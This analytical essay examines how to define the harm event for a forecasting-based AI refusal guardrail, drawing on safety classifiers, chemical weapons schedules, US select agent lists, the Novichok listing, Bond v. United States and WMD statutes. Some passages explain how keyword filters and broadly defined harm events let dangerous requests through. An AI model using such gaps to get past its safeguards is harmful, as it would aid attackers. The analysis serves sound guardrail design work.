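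Across eight sets of test answers, the best version of CourtGuard had an average F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for Llama Guard 4, 0.78 for gpt-oss-safeguard, and 0.84 for WildGuard, the strongest fixed classifier in the comparison. The lead over WildGuard is small, and some test sets contained a few hundred answers or fewer. Suleymanov and colleagues also replaced the policy with one on Wikipedia vandalism, and the system classified a balanced sample of 100 edits with 90% accuracy. However, vandalism is visible in the edit itself, and none of these tests compared the practical-threat score with later events.

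### The case for labelling answers

The builders of these systems have a strong practical reason to judge text. A person can read an answer and label it at once. The previous section's example of H, a chemical weapon produced in Canada by the end of 2031, may take five years to resolve, and it will hopefully resolve to "no", which would give the builders very little to learn from. The 2024 MLCommons draft notes a lack of reliable data on harms from AI, but MLCommons could still write hundreds of dangerous-sounding phrases, turn them into questions and see how chatbots replied.

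Answers can also be labelled in bulk, whereas nobody could assemble thousands of nerve-agent attacks for experts to label. Ghosh and colleagues considered human judgement the best available standard, but people could not mark every answer from every chatbot. They therefore used a group of AI models to judge the answers and checked a small share of those judgements against human ratings, which still leaves room for disagreement over borderline answers. For the Roblox test, Nandwana and colleagues had three policy experts label each example and required two of them to agree.

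The customers for such tests, such as a company choosing between two chatbots, also need results quickly. Peter Mattson, one of the chairs of the AILuminate project, told AIwire in *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that the project's subject is "AI product safety", meaning near-term hazards to users or from them. AILuminate grades each chatbot by how often its answers break the rules. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as often as a reference system, and "Excellent" means fewer than one answer in a thousand.

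### Using a category as the harm event

The same categories are poorly suited to a refusal estimate because they classify answers, whereas the guardrail needs an outcome. Rewording a category as "This answer enables the creation of nerve gas" doesn't fully solve this, because whether the statement is true depends on who is reading. The same answer might help a trained chemist with a laboratory make the gas and be useless to almost everyone else. Annotators avoid this problem by asking whether the information is common knowledge, which they can judge without knowing the reader.

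If we remove the reference to an answer from S9, the remaining text is "the creation of weapons of mass destruction". This describes an event but specifies no date or place, and governments that maintain nuclear arsenals may create such weapons every year.

Intent counts only as far as the text shows it. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to assume good intentions when a case is truly ambiguous and to be stricter when a user reveals bad ones. The weapons category doesn't mention what a weapon's maker wants to do with it. AILuminate tests one question and one answer at a time, so it can't detect a user who collects a recipe piece by piece.

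None of the categories measures how large a harm is. AILuminate's grades are based on the number of violating answers, so a defamatory sentence and a method for making anthrax each add one to the total. Calvi and colleagues deliberately separated their test categories by type of harm, not severity. They did assign the categories to tiers such as "critical" and "medium", but the tiers rank kinds of content and don't measure the number of victims.

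This matters most for weapons, because cluster munitions share a category with fission bombs and anthrax. Suppose a designer defines H as the creation of any weapon in the category by a non-state group within some period. As invented numbers, say the chance of a high-yield explosive is 20% and the chance of a biological weapon is one in a million. Suppose an answer makes the biological weapon a hundred times more likely, raising its chance to one in 10,000. If H covered only biological weapons, the log-odds would rise by 4.6, and any sensible guardrail would withhold the answer. If H covers the whole category and the two risks are independent, the log-odds rise by only about 0.0005. The existing risk of explosives hides the change almost completely, so the guardrail allows the answer. A designer would need a separate H for each kind of weapon, or a minimum number of deaths high enough to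 exclude most bombs.

The taxonomies come closest to the guardrail's method when they consider what the AI contributes. Ghosh and colleagues allow common knowledge, which roughly compares an answer with what the user could have found anyway. They don't apply this comparison consistently, because they also want chatbots to avoid giving bomb recipes that are already on the internet. A company has good reason to keep its product from printing such recipes, but a guardrail that forecasts risk might estimate that one more copy of an easily found recipe adds very little and release it.

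The pharmacist's question about antidotes does not violate the weapons category in Llama Guard or AILuminate. An answer that gives only a probability of 0.7 could still violate their specialised advice categories, because Llama Guard's definition covers any specialised medical advice and AILuminate requires a disclaimer.

A designer could instead use a classifier as a first filter, much as OpenAI does for biology, and estimate harm only for questions that touch a dangerous subject. This would save a great deal of computation, but it would also let through the poisoner's ordinary question about delivery times, because nothing in its wording belongs to any category.

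## Lists of controlled agents define harm by named items

The harm event adapted from Anthropic's policy does not define "chemical weapon", but a designer could define the term by pointing to a list of controlled chemicals. Governments have spent decades deciding which chemicals and pathogens to control. A list-based definition covers only the items it names, so it leaves much less room for argument than the word "weapon" does.

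### How the lists work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members, has had three schedules of chemicals since it came into force in 1997. Member states decide what goes on them through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out what they should consider. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and that somebody has developed or used as weapons, or that could easily serve as weapons. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large quantities, and Schedule 3 is for those that industry may make in large quantities. All three also cover precursors, the ingredients of toxic chemicals.

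Once a chemical is on a schedule, member states must declare the sites that work with it and admit inspectors. The amounts that trigger these duties vary widely by schedule. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that laboratories are exempt if they make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. For Schedule 3, sites must make an advance declaration only if they will produce more than 30 tonnes of a chemical in a year, which is 300,000 times as much, according to the UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

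In the United States, "select agents" are pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The health department decides which agents to list as threats to people, the agriculture department decides on those that threaten animals and crops, and the two share responsibility for agents that do both. The agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) gives the department's criteria in a 2024 rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication*. Officials consider the damage an agent does, how it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. Since 2018 they have also had to consider whether the harm to research on the disease would outweigh the benefit of listing the agent. The fifth criterion is anything else the Secretary of Agriculture thinks appropriate.

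A laboratory that holds a select agent must register with the government, have its staff vetted, document transfers, and report any theft, loss or release. The regulations exclude small amounts of toxins.

The Australia Group coordinates export controls among more than 40 governments. It began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly from materials bought through ordinary trade. The group has no treaty, and its members agree by consensus on common lists of precursors, pathogens, toxins and equipment. They weigh each item's usefulness to a weapons programme against the burden on legitimate trade. Each member then writes the items into its own export law. Exporters need a licence for listed items, and officials consider the buyer and the stated use before granting one. National rules usually exempt some mixtures that contain little of a listed chemical, as well as consumer goods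 packaged for retail sale.

Companies that make synthetic DNA use lists differently, comparing each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. Under an April 2024 White House framework, federally funded laboratories were to buy only from companies that do this. The framework's initial set of organisms came from the select agent and export lists, and it excluded sequences that unregulated organisms share. A match doesn't automatically block the order, but the company has to check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

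### The regulators' case for lists

Factory managers, customs officers and laboratory safety staff have to apply these rules, and few of them are weapons experts. A list lets them look up whether a chemical is covered. An undated edition of the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* guide includes a flow chart for working out whether a site has to make a declaration. The OPCW also publishes a handbook of scheduled chemicals that member states have declared. It covers 2,236 chemicals, is indexed by registry number and can be searched online, according to *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Two inspectors who identify the same chemical should agree on its schedule without having to guess its owner's intentions.

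Lists also give people notice, which matters because breaking these rules can be a crime. A company can check its products against a list before starting production and has time to adjust when the rules change. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) explains that a change to the schedules binds every member 180 days after formal notification, even if individual countries don't ratify it.

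A forecast would benefit from the same precision. A predictor can learn whether a chemical is in Schedule 1, so nearly all the uncertainty in its estimate would be about what people will do.

This precision has limits. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) points out that some entries name a single chemical while others describe whole families of related molecules, so nobody can write out everything the schedules cover. An inspector who meets a new member of a family must apply the description rather than look up a name. Names also change. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* records that the US health department, in its latest revision, updated its entry for Ebola virus but decided not to rename monkeypox virus as mpox virus. Software that searched only for the listed name would miss a question that called the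 virus mpox.

The chemical schedules also serve a narrower purpose than defining harm. The OPCW's annex says that they identify the chemicals to which inspection and declaration measures apply and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people, whether or not it is on a schedule. The TribLive headline *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* blurs this difference and could give the impression that attacking someone with Novichok had been legal until then.

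### Novichok and the limits of a list

Novichok is a class of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about it by the 1990s but did not try to include it in the original schedules, because they feared that doing so would expose their intelligence sources and draw attention to a new kind of weapon. More careful drafting would not have closed this gap, since the people who write a public list may have good reasons not to name some of the most dangerous items they know of.

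On 4 March 2018, someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. In nearby Amesbury that June, two people found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same chemical. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed it on her wrists and died nine days later. Britain accused Russia, which denied any involvement. By mid-April, laboratories working for the OPCW had confirmed Britain's identification of the Salisbury chemical, and Guatemala's delegation had asked whether an attack with an unlisted substance should lead to a change in the schedules. The process took until 2020:

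- In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1.
- On 30 November 2018, Russia proposed five groups of chemicals of its own, two of which overlapped with the joint proposal.
- On 14 January 2019, the OPCW's Executive Council recommended the joint proposal. On 25 February it rejected Russia's, because members disagreed about whether one of the five groups met the criteria.
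- On 9 April 2019, Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all members.
- On 27 November 2019, after Russia had dropped the disputed group, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus.
- On 7 June 2020, the changes came into force, as OPCW (2019) had announced.

These were the first changes to the schedules, and they came 27 months after the Salisbury attack. About ten weeks later, in August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not on any schedule. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until 2019, concludes that no list, however long and sophisticated, will ever be complete.

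A designer who relied on the schedules would have had the same problem. Suppose that in January 2018 the designer had defined H as "a Schedule 1 chemical kills someone in the United Kingdom this year". H would have remained false after Sturgess's death, although nobody disputed that a nerve agent had killed her. A guardrail using that H would have had no basis for withholding an answer that helped the poisoners. If H had been defined as "a nerve agent kills someone", her death would have made it true, and investigators could have confirmed this without any change to the schedules.

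The two proposals also differed in how much they covered. The joint proposal described its families so broadly that Kelle estimates they include about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting some further variations. Russia's versions of the same two families covered seven molecules. Russian diplomats objected that the broad description might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity, while some academics thought that even the two proposals together left out too much. These complaints could both be right, because a broad family entry covers future variants but also includes some fairly harmless ones, and it still misses weapons outside the family.

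DNA screening has a similar weakness, since proteins redesigned by researchers have exposed gaps in screening based on lists.

### How five agents left the American list

Lists can also shrink. In December 2024, the US government removed five agents from the select agent regulations, effective 16 January 2025. They were the African horse sickness virus, a plant pathogen, and three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause disease in livestock and sometimes in people.

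APHIS gave several reasons. It judged that terrorists were unlikely to use these agents, partly because most would be hard to spread effectively. Doctors can treat brucellosis with common antibiotics, and vaccines exist for some of the animal diseases. Many researchers and livestock groups also complained that the regulations were delaying work on better vaccines. APHIS (2024) said that lifting these barriers would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics". Of the comments on *Brucella*, 55 supported removing at least one species and two opposed it.

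One opponent of delisting the horse virus pointed out that it kills many of the animals it infects. APHIS agreed that the disease is deadly but replied that the law also required it to consider how likely terrorists are to use an agent and what would happen if they did. Officials therefore do something close to forecasting when they write the list: they estimate likelihood and severity, allow for the burden of regulation, and reduce the result to a yes or no. A designer who uses the finished list as H gets only the yes or no, without the estimates behind it. Losing the criterion about research matters particularly because it accounts for the harm that a restriction can do.

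The list also changes slowly. By law, officials are supposed to review it every two years, but APHIS first asked for comments on these removals in March 2020, almost five years before they took effect.

Removing a pathogen from the list doesn't make it safer. APHIS stressed that the recommended laboratory precautions for *Brucella* stayed the same and that vets would still have to report outbreaks. But if H had been "someone deliberately releases a select agent in the United States", its probability would have dropped slightly on 16 January 2025 because the regulations changed. A designer can prevent this by fixing the date of the list, as in "an agent that was on the list on 1 January 2027", but the definition would then miss anything officials added later.

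### Wider definitions, catch-all clauses and faster updates

Regulators know that lists have gaps, and one remedy is to define the danger by its effects. On 28 July 2026, the White House released a policy that bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, writes that the policy replaces oversight built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the research's possible consequences. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines the research by what it does to an agent. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the number of such outcomes as seven, including greater transmissibility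 and resistance to treatment. The select agent regulations rest on a separate law.

Scientists' reactions to the policy show that regulators give up predictability when they abandon a list. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of risky research, said that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report in Chinese. Other scientists complained that they could not tell in advance whether an experiment would break the rules. About half of the 40 projects that the government had paused in 2025 over concerns about risky research involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy's broadly defined categories and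 warned that shutting down such work would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

Vagueness causes fewer problems in a forecast than in a regulation. A researcher has to know whether an experiment is allowed before starting it, whereas a predictor can give a 70% probability that a borderline case would count and use that in the calculation. Vagueness causes difficulty later, when someone checking the forecasts has to decide whether H happened. Experts could take months to settle whether something is "a pathogen that spreads more easily than the natural strain", while checking whether it is named on a list might take minutes.

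Export law supplements its lists with a catch-all clause. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if the authorities warn that it may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter who knows of such a plan has to tell the authorities. The clause covers new chemicals and ordinary equipment without requiring a licence for every shipment of glassware, but it depends on somebody knowing or suspecting what the buyer intends. Intelligence agencies can sometimes give a customs office that information, whereas a chatbot usually has only the conversation to go on.

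A third option is to update the lists faster. Costanzi and Koblentz recommended further additions to the chemical schedules in 2020, before the first set had come into force. The treaty's procedure already allows fairly quick changes, and disagreement between governments caused most of the delay over Novichok. An AI developer with its own list could change it overnight, but could add only agents it had heard of. If it published the list, it would also face the dilemma about secrecy that governments have long faced.

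A combination would probably work better for a guardrail than any of these alone. H could refer to "a chemical in Schedule 1 on 1 January 2027, or any other chemical that attacks the nervous system in the same way". Most cases would be easy to check against the schedule, and the second half would cover an unlisted nerve agent such as the one used on Navalny.

### Adding a verb

Even a good list names chemicals and viruses rather than events, so the designer has to add a verb, a place and a time period, as in "someone releases Ebola virus in Canada before 2032". Whether the system refuses can depend on the verb.

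Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawful laboratories in one country hold a listed pathogen. Over five years, there is a 1% chance that someone acquires it illegally, and one in ten people who did so would release it. There is a separate 5% chance that a laboratory releases some by accident. A chatbot might give answer A, which would double the chance of illegal acquisition, or answer B, which would double the chance that someone who already has the pathogen illegally releases it.

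| H: within five years, someone... | Probability if the system abstains | Rise in log-odds from A | Rise in log-odds from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| possesses the pathogen | Practically 100% | 0 | 0 |
| acquires it illegally | 1% | 0.70 | 0 |
| releases it on purpose | 0.1% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| releases it, on purpose or by accident | 5.1% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold both answers if H is a deliberate release, only A if H is illegal acquisition, and neither if H is possession or any release. Defining H with "makes" would give different results again, because it leaves out someone who steals the pathogen from a laboratory.

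The later events are better for the guardrail because they also reflect help with the earlier steps, but the earlier events are easier to check. Registered laboratories must report thefts, losses and releases, so regulators have records of real cases for testing a predictor. APHIS proposed formal definitions of all three words in January 2024 but left them out of the final rule that December. A designer might use deliberate release as H and check the predictor's calibration on reported thefts and losses, if the reports are complete enough to trust.

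As the table shows, the designer also has to add intent to the definition of H. The list covers a named pathogen regardless of what its owner plans to do, so an inspector can apply it without judging intent. But without words like "illegally" or "on purpose", H would include lawful research and accidents.

The lists also don't specify severity. Until January 2025, the select agent regulations covered both Ebola virus and the plant pathogen, so "someone releases a select agent" could have meant an epidemic or a poor harvest. Regulators label the most dangerous agents "Tier 1", which carries extra security requirements, and they added Nipah virus to that group in the 2024 revision. But the label ranks agents and doesn't indicate how many people a particular release would kill. The chemical thresholds don't measure severity either, because 30 tonnes is the amount at which a factory has to file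 a form.

Lists have a clear advantage over the usage policies and hazard taxonomies because they contain no words like "assist" or "enable" that distort the guardrail's comparison.

### What a listed name in a question reveals

Refusing every question that mentions a listed agent would mostly block innocent people, though it would be much simpler than making a forecast. These names come up constantly in farming, medicine, history and the news. Someone asking about *Brucella*, for example, is far more likely to own cattle than to be planning an attack.

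Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users, and two of them are planning an attack with a listed agent. One of the two mentions the agent by name, and so does one in every 1,000 of the other users. A filter that searches for the name would flag about 20,001 people, only one of whom is planning an attack, and would miss the other planner. Mentioning the name raises the chance that a user is planning an attack from one in 10 million to about one in 20,000. That chance is still tiny, and it would fall further once planners learned to avoid the name.

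An agent's name in a question is also a poor guide to what the answer would do. Even the dangerous user might ask only for the date the government listed the agent, and a truthful reply would not make an attack more likely. For the same reason, the pharmacist's question about antidotes would get an answer if H were the deliberate release of a Schedule 1 chemical, but a filter on names could block it.

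## Weapons law defines harm by purpose and type of weapon

The treaty that contains the chemical schedules defines a chemical weapon by what somebody intends to do with a chemical, so the definition covers agents that no government has listed. Other weapons laws define weapons by type of device. A designer can take official definitions of "chemical weapon", "biological weapon" and "weapon of mass destruction" from these texts.

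### Any toxic chemical, unless the purpose is permitted

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014) quotes the main parts of Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes.

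Under this purpose-based definition, an item counts as a weapon because of what somebody intends to do with it. A water company's chlorine is therefore not a weapon, but if a thief steals a cylinder of it intending to release the gas in a railway station, the cylinder becomes a weapon as soon as the thief has it, even if no gas ever escapes.

Because of the condition about type and quantity, a chemical can be a weapon even if the person holding it intends a peaceful use. The two people who found the perfume bottle in Amesbury in 2018 presumably thought it held perfume, and wearing perfume is a peaceful purpose. The liquid was not yet on any schedule, but it was still a chemical weapon because nobody needs a nerve agent for perfume.

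Congress copied the definition almost word for word into federal criminal law in 1998. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) chapter sets out four groups of permitted purposes:

- peaceful activities, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity;
- law enforcement, including riot control and executions.

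The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has an older version of the rule. Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in war. The article names no pathogens, and it refers to justification instead of intention, which shifts some of the attention from the owner's intentions to the agents they hold.

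American law defines biological weapons offences by both purpose and type of agent. Section 175 of the federal criminal code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), makes it a crime to possess a biological agent "for use as a weapon", which covers any purpose that isn't peaceful, and sets a maximum sentence of life. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify under the circumstances. For this offence, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone planned an attack. Another section of the same chapter punishes people who possess an agent on the select agent list without registering, whatever their purpose.

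Negotiators had good reasons not to define chemical weapons by a closed list. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, but industry still needed it, so a list would have had to either ban an essential chemical or omit a known weapon. A list would also have shown weapons designers which chemicals to avoid. A rule based on purpose lets industry keep using useful chemicals and also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

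The rule also suits a treaty meant to cover more than armies. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned chemical weapons only in war. The Supreme Court recounts that Iraq's use of nerve agents and mustard gas in the 1980s built support for a stronger ban, and that Japanese extremists carried out two sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995, after countries had begun to sign the new treaty. Members must forbid people under their jurisdiction to do what the treaty forbids governments to do, which is how a definition written with armies and terrorists in mind came to apply to a quarrel between two friends in Pennsylvania.

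### The case of the burned thumb

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant and that the father was Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and ordered a vial of potassium dichromate from Amazon. Photographers use potassium dichromate to make prints. Both chemicals can kill in high enough doses. Nobody disputed that Bond did not want to kill Haynes and hoped only to give her an uncomfortable rash.

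Between November 2006 and June 2007, Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she got a minor burn on her thumb and rinsed it with water. She called the local police repeatedly, but they took no action. Postal inspectors then put up cameras, which filmed Bond stealing an envelope from the mailbox and stuffing potassium dichromate into the muffler of Haynes's car.

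Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but reserved the right to appeal, and received six years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014).

Under a literal reading of the law, her chemicals were toxic chemicals because they could cause death or permanent harm. They were also chemical weapons because hurting a rival is not a peaceful purpose, and she had used them. The only injury was a burned thumb, but that made no difference because the definition depends on what a chemical can do and what its user intends. The federal appeals court upheld her conviction, although it found the law's breadth striking and remarked that it turned every kitchen cupboard in America into a potential chemical weapons cache.

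Bond had offered the judges a narrower reading, in which "peaceful" meant "not warlike", so smearing chemicals on a mailbox would count as peaceful. Justice Antonin Scalia later objected that Congress had written a separate exception for pepper spray and other self-defence devices, which would be unnecessary if every use short of war were already peaceful.

All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, relied on the division of power between the federal government and the states. States normally prosecute local assaults, and the majority would not assume that Congress meant to take over that work unless it had clearly said so. They found no such clear statement in the definition of a chemical weapon, broad as it was. Read literally, the definition would have covered household detergent,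 and a parent who considered poisoning the goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would have broken the law.

Roberts also wrote for the majority that an educated speaker of English would not describe what Bond did as using a chemical weapon. The phrase's natural meaning depends on both the chemicals and the circumstances, so the same two substances might be chemical weapons if someone used them to poison a city's water supply. The government could identify only a handful of earlier prosecutions under the law, most of which involved terrorist plots or substances that could severely harm many people. Pennsylvania had its own laws against assault and harassment, although its authorities had charged Bond only with a minor offence over phone calls and letters.

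Scalia thought the majority had rewritten a clear law. Congress had supplied its own definition, and he argued that courts must follow an explicit definition even where it departs from ordinary usage, since otherwise there would be little point in writing one. He thought the ordinary meaning of "weapon" could help resolve an ambiguity in the definition but could not create one. He also thought the new test gave people no fair warning of what was illegal, and asked whether detergent would become a weapon in a neighbourhood drinking fountain if it was not one under the sink, and whether the law would cover killing a goldfish to threaten its owner, a member of Congress. Scalia would have overturned the conviction for a different reason, which was that the power to make treaties did not give Congress the power to pass this law. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito agreed with him that the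 statute covered Bond's conduct.

The majority doubted that the treaty covered Bond's conduct but did not decide the question. Rietiker (2014), in *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court*, argues that it plainly did, because members promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, in peacetime as well as in war. He still considers the prosecution disproportionate and notes that the treaty doesn't oblige governments to prosecute every minor case. He worries that the narrow reading could hinder prosecutions for more serious attacks, such as throwing acid at women. This concern seems fair, since acid attacks are usually as local and personal as Bond's, though far more damaging.

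The choice between these readings could matter more to a refusal estimate than any detail of the predictor. Suppose H is "someone in the United States uses a chemical weapon within five years". On Scalia's reading, H includes every deliberate poisoning and every harmful chemical smeared on a door knob. H is then practically certain, so the guardrail would release even a recipe for nerve gas. On the majority's reading, H is rare enough to be useful, but its boundary depends on what an ordinary speaker would call a weapon, though that vagueness would matter less in a forecast than in a criminal law.

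### When a bomb is a weapon of mass destruction

The phrase "weapon of mass destruction" suggests a definition based on the size of the harm, which would be closer to what a guardrail needs. The United Nations adopted a definition in 1948 to decide which weapons fell outside the remit of its Commission for Conventional Armaments. It covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with comparable destructive effect. The last category extends the definition to new technologies, roughly as the purpose rule covers new chemicals, but it uses destructive effect as the test.

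US criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction much more broadly, and none of the categories in its definition requires more than one victim. Section 2332a of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to use such a weapon without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. The term covers weapons designed or intended to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals, weapons involving a biological agent or toxin, and weapons designed to release dangerous levels of radiation. It also covers "any destructive device", a term from federal firearms law that includes ordinary bombs, grenades and mines.

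In April 2013, two brothers set off two homemade pressure-cooker bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring hundreds. Prosecutors charged the surviving brother, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, with using a weapon of mass destruction, and a jury convicted him in 2015. Prosecutors did not have to show that his bombs could destroy a city block or were unusual in any way. The breadth of the legal definition is useful to prosecutors because one offence covers terrorists with very different weapons and carries a sentence of up to life in prison, or the death penalty if someone dies.

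Congress has changed section 2332a several times. It replaced "poison gas" with a broader phrase about toxic chemicals in 1996, and "a disease organism" with biological agents, toxins and vectors in 2002. The 1998 law that created the separate chemical weapons offence also removed chemical weapons from section 2332a, and Congress did not put them back until 2004. A designer who defined H in 2000 as a violation of section 2332a would therefore have counted a hand grenade attack as "mass destruction", but not a sarin attack.

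The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for a 1996 law on preparing for terrorist attacks give the same phrase another meaning. Section 2302 of title 50 covers a weapon or device that is intended, or has the capability, to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" through chemicals, disease or radiation. It is the only one of these statutes that refers to the number of victims, but Congress did not say how many people count as significant. The section does not cover ordinary explosives, and the law's purpose helps explain why. Congress wanted to improve how federal, state and local agencies respond to such attacks, and rescuers at a poison gas release need equipment and training that they would not need at a bombing.

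The American military has its own definition of WMD. *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) cites a military dictionary that limits the term to CBRN weapons that can do very great damage or kill and injure many people. Four invented incidents show how much these definitions differ when read literally.

| Weapon or method | UN, 1948 | Section 2332a | Section 2302 | Military dictionary |
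|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pressure-cooker bomb in a crowd | No | Yes | No | No |
| A letter with enough toxin to kill one person | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nerve agent in a busy railway station | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A computer attack that opens a dam and drowns a town | Arguable | No | No | No |

*Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (Carus, 2012), a survey for the US National Defense University, counts more than 50 definitions of the term with some official or semi-official standing and sorts most of them into six basic types. (The abstract says more than 40 definitions and five types.) Carus found that even the Defense Department's own definitions were fundamentally inconsistent with one another, and that some differed from the White House's. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) cites an earlier edition of the survey as evidence of "profound uncertainty" about what the term means.

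Governments can tolerate this disagreement because each agency can use the definition that suits its work. A predictor given only the phrase "weapon of mass destruction" would have to spread its probability over all the plausible meanings. One common meaning comes from section 2332a, which includes bombs and grenades, so much of the estimate could reflect ordinary bombings unless the designer specifies a narrower definition.

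### Forecasting what somebody intends

The purpose rule is the most useful part of weapons law for a designer who worries about new agents. It would have covered the unlisted nerve agent used on Navalny, and it would cover a new one invented by an AI system. But under this rule, whether something counts as harm depends on somebody's intent.

Suppose H is "someone in Canada possesses a chemical weapon". Because the definition depends on purpose, H becomes true when a man decides to use the rat poison in his shed on his brother, and the poison stops being a weapon if he changes his mind. Nobody else may ever know what he intended, so nobody could check the forecast against what happened. Canada has millions of sheds, so the probability of H is also close to 100% before the chatbot answers anything.

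The treaty's wording leaves open whose intention counts, which matters in Bond's case. Her employer presumably kept the arsenic compound for industrial purposes. On the literal reading, the same compound became a chemical weapon once she stole it, because her purpose replaced her employer's. A predictor therefore has to consider everyone who might later get hold of a chemical, rather than classify it only once.

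Courts also judge intentions, but they do so after the act and with evidence about a particular person. By the time prosecutors charged Bond, investigators knew about the affair and the stolen chemical, and they had film of her at the mailbox and the car. Suppose she had asked a chatbot, before her first visit, whether potassium dichromate irritates the skin. A photographer about to use the chemical should ask the same question. Refusing to answer would have withheld a safety warning from photographers and done little to stop Bond, a microbiologist who already knew enough to choose the chemical.

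A predictor can estimate how many of these people mean harm, how much the answer would help those who do, and how likely they are to succeed, without deciding which of them is asking. Learning to make these estimates well is difficult. Court records provide few examples, because only a handful of people had faced charges under the chemical weapons statute by 2014. The records also omit anyone the police never caught, and an acquittal may mean only that the prosecution lacked proof. A predictor that learned about hostile purposes from convictions alone might partly learn which cases prosecutors prefer to bring.

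A designer could rely less on intention by borrowing from the lesser biological weapons offence and defining H as someone holding a pathogen of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Inspectors could check this from the laboratory, the size of the stock and the research plans. However, the test would miss a vaccine scientist who had full justification for the stock but secretly planned to release it. It could also catch a careless collector who had no plan to cause harm.

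Another solution is to apply the intent test to an act instead of an object. The definition "someone deliberately exposes other people to a toxic chemical in order to hurt them" still depends on a mental state, but only at the moment of exposure. A deliberate poisoning leaves victims, residues and often witnesses, so investigators have much more evidence than they would if someone storing a chemical had only changed their mind about how to use it. This wording also keeps the main advantage of the purpose rule, which is that it covers any toxic chemical, known or unknown.

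### From a prohibited act to many deaths

A designer would have to remove some other words from the statutes. Section 229, the chemical weapons offence, also forbids people to "assist or induce, in any way" a violation, according to the U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities*, and the treaty has a similar clause. Such words make sense in a criminal law, because a person who knowingly supplies a poisoner deserves punishment even for a small part in the crime. In H they would distort the comparison between answering and staying silent, as the wording of the usage policies would.

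Section 2332a applies only to weapons used "without lawful authority", so it would not count the victims of a government that had authorised itself to use one. Exemptions for permitted purposes have the same effect. For example, an execution by poison kills someone with a toxic chemical but is not a chemical attack under US law. A designer may want these exclusions, but they reflect decisions about who may use force and don't measure how much harm it does.

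The largest gap in these definitions is severity. Under sections 229 and 2332a, a death affects the sentence but is not required for the crime, so either section can cover both a threat that hurts nobody and an attack that kills thousands. Criminal law has to work this way so that police can arrest a bomber before the bomb goes off. But if the concern is mass death, a guardrail based on these crimes can block requests that don't risk it and allow requests that do.

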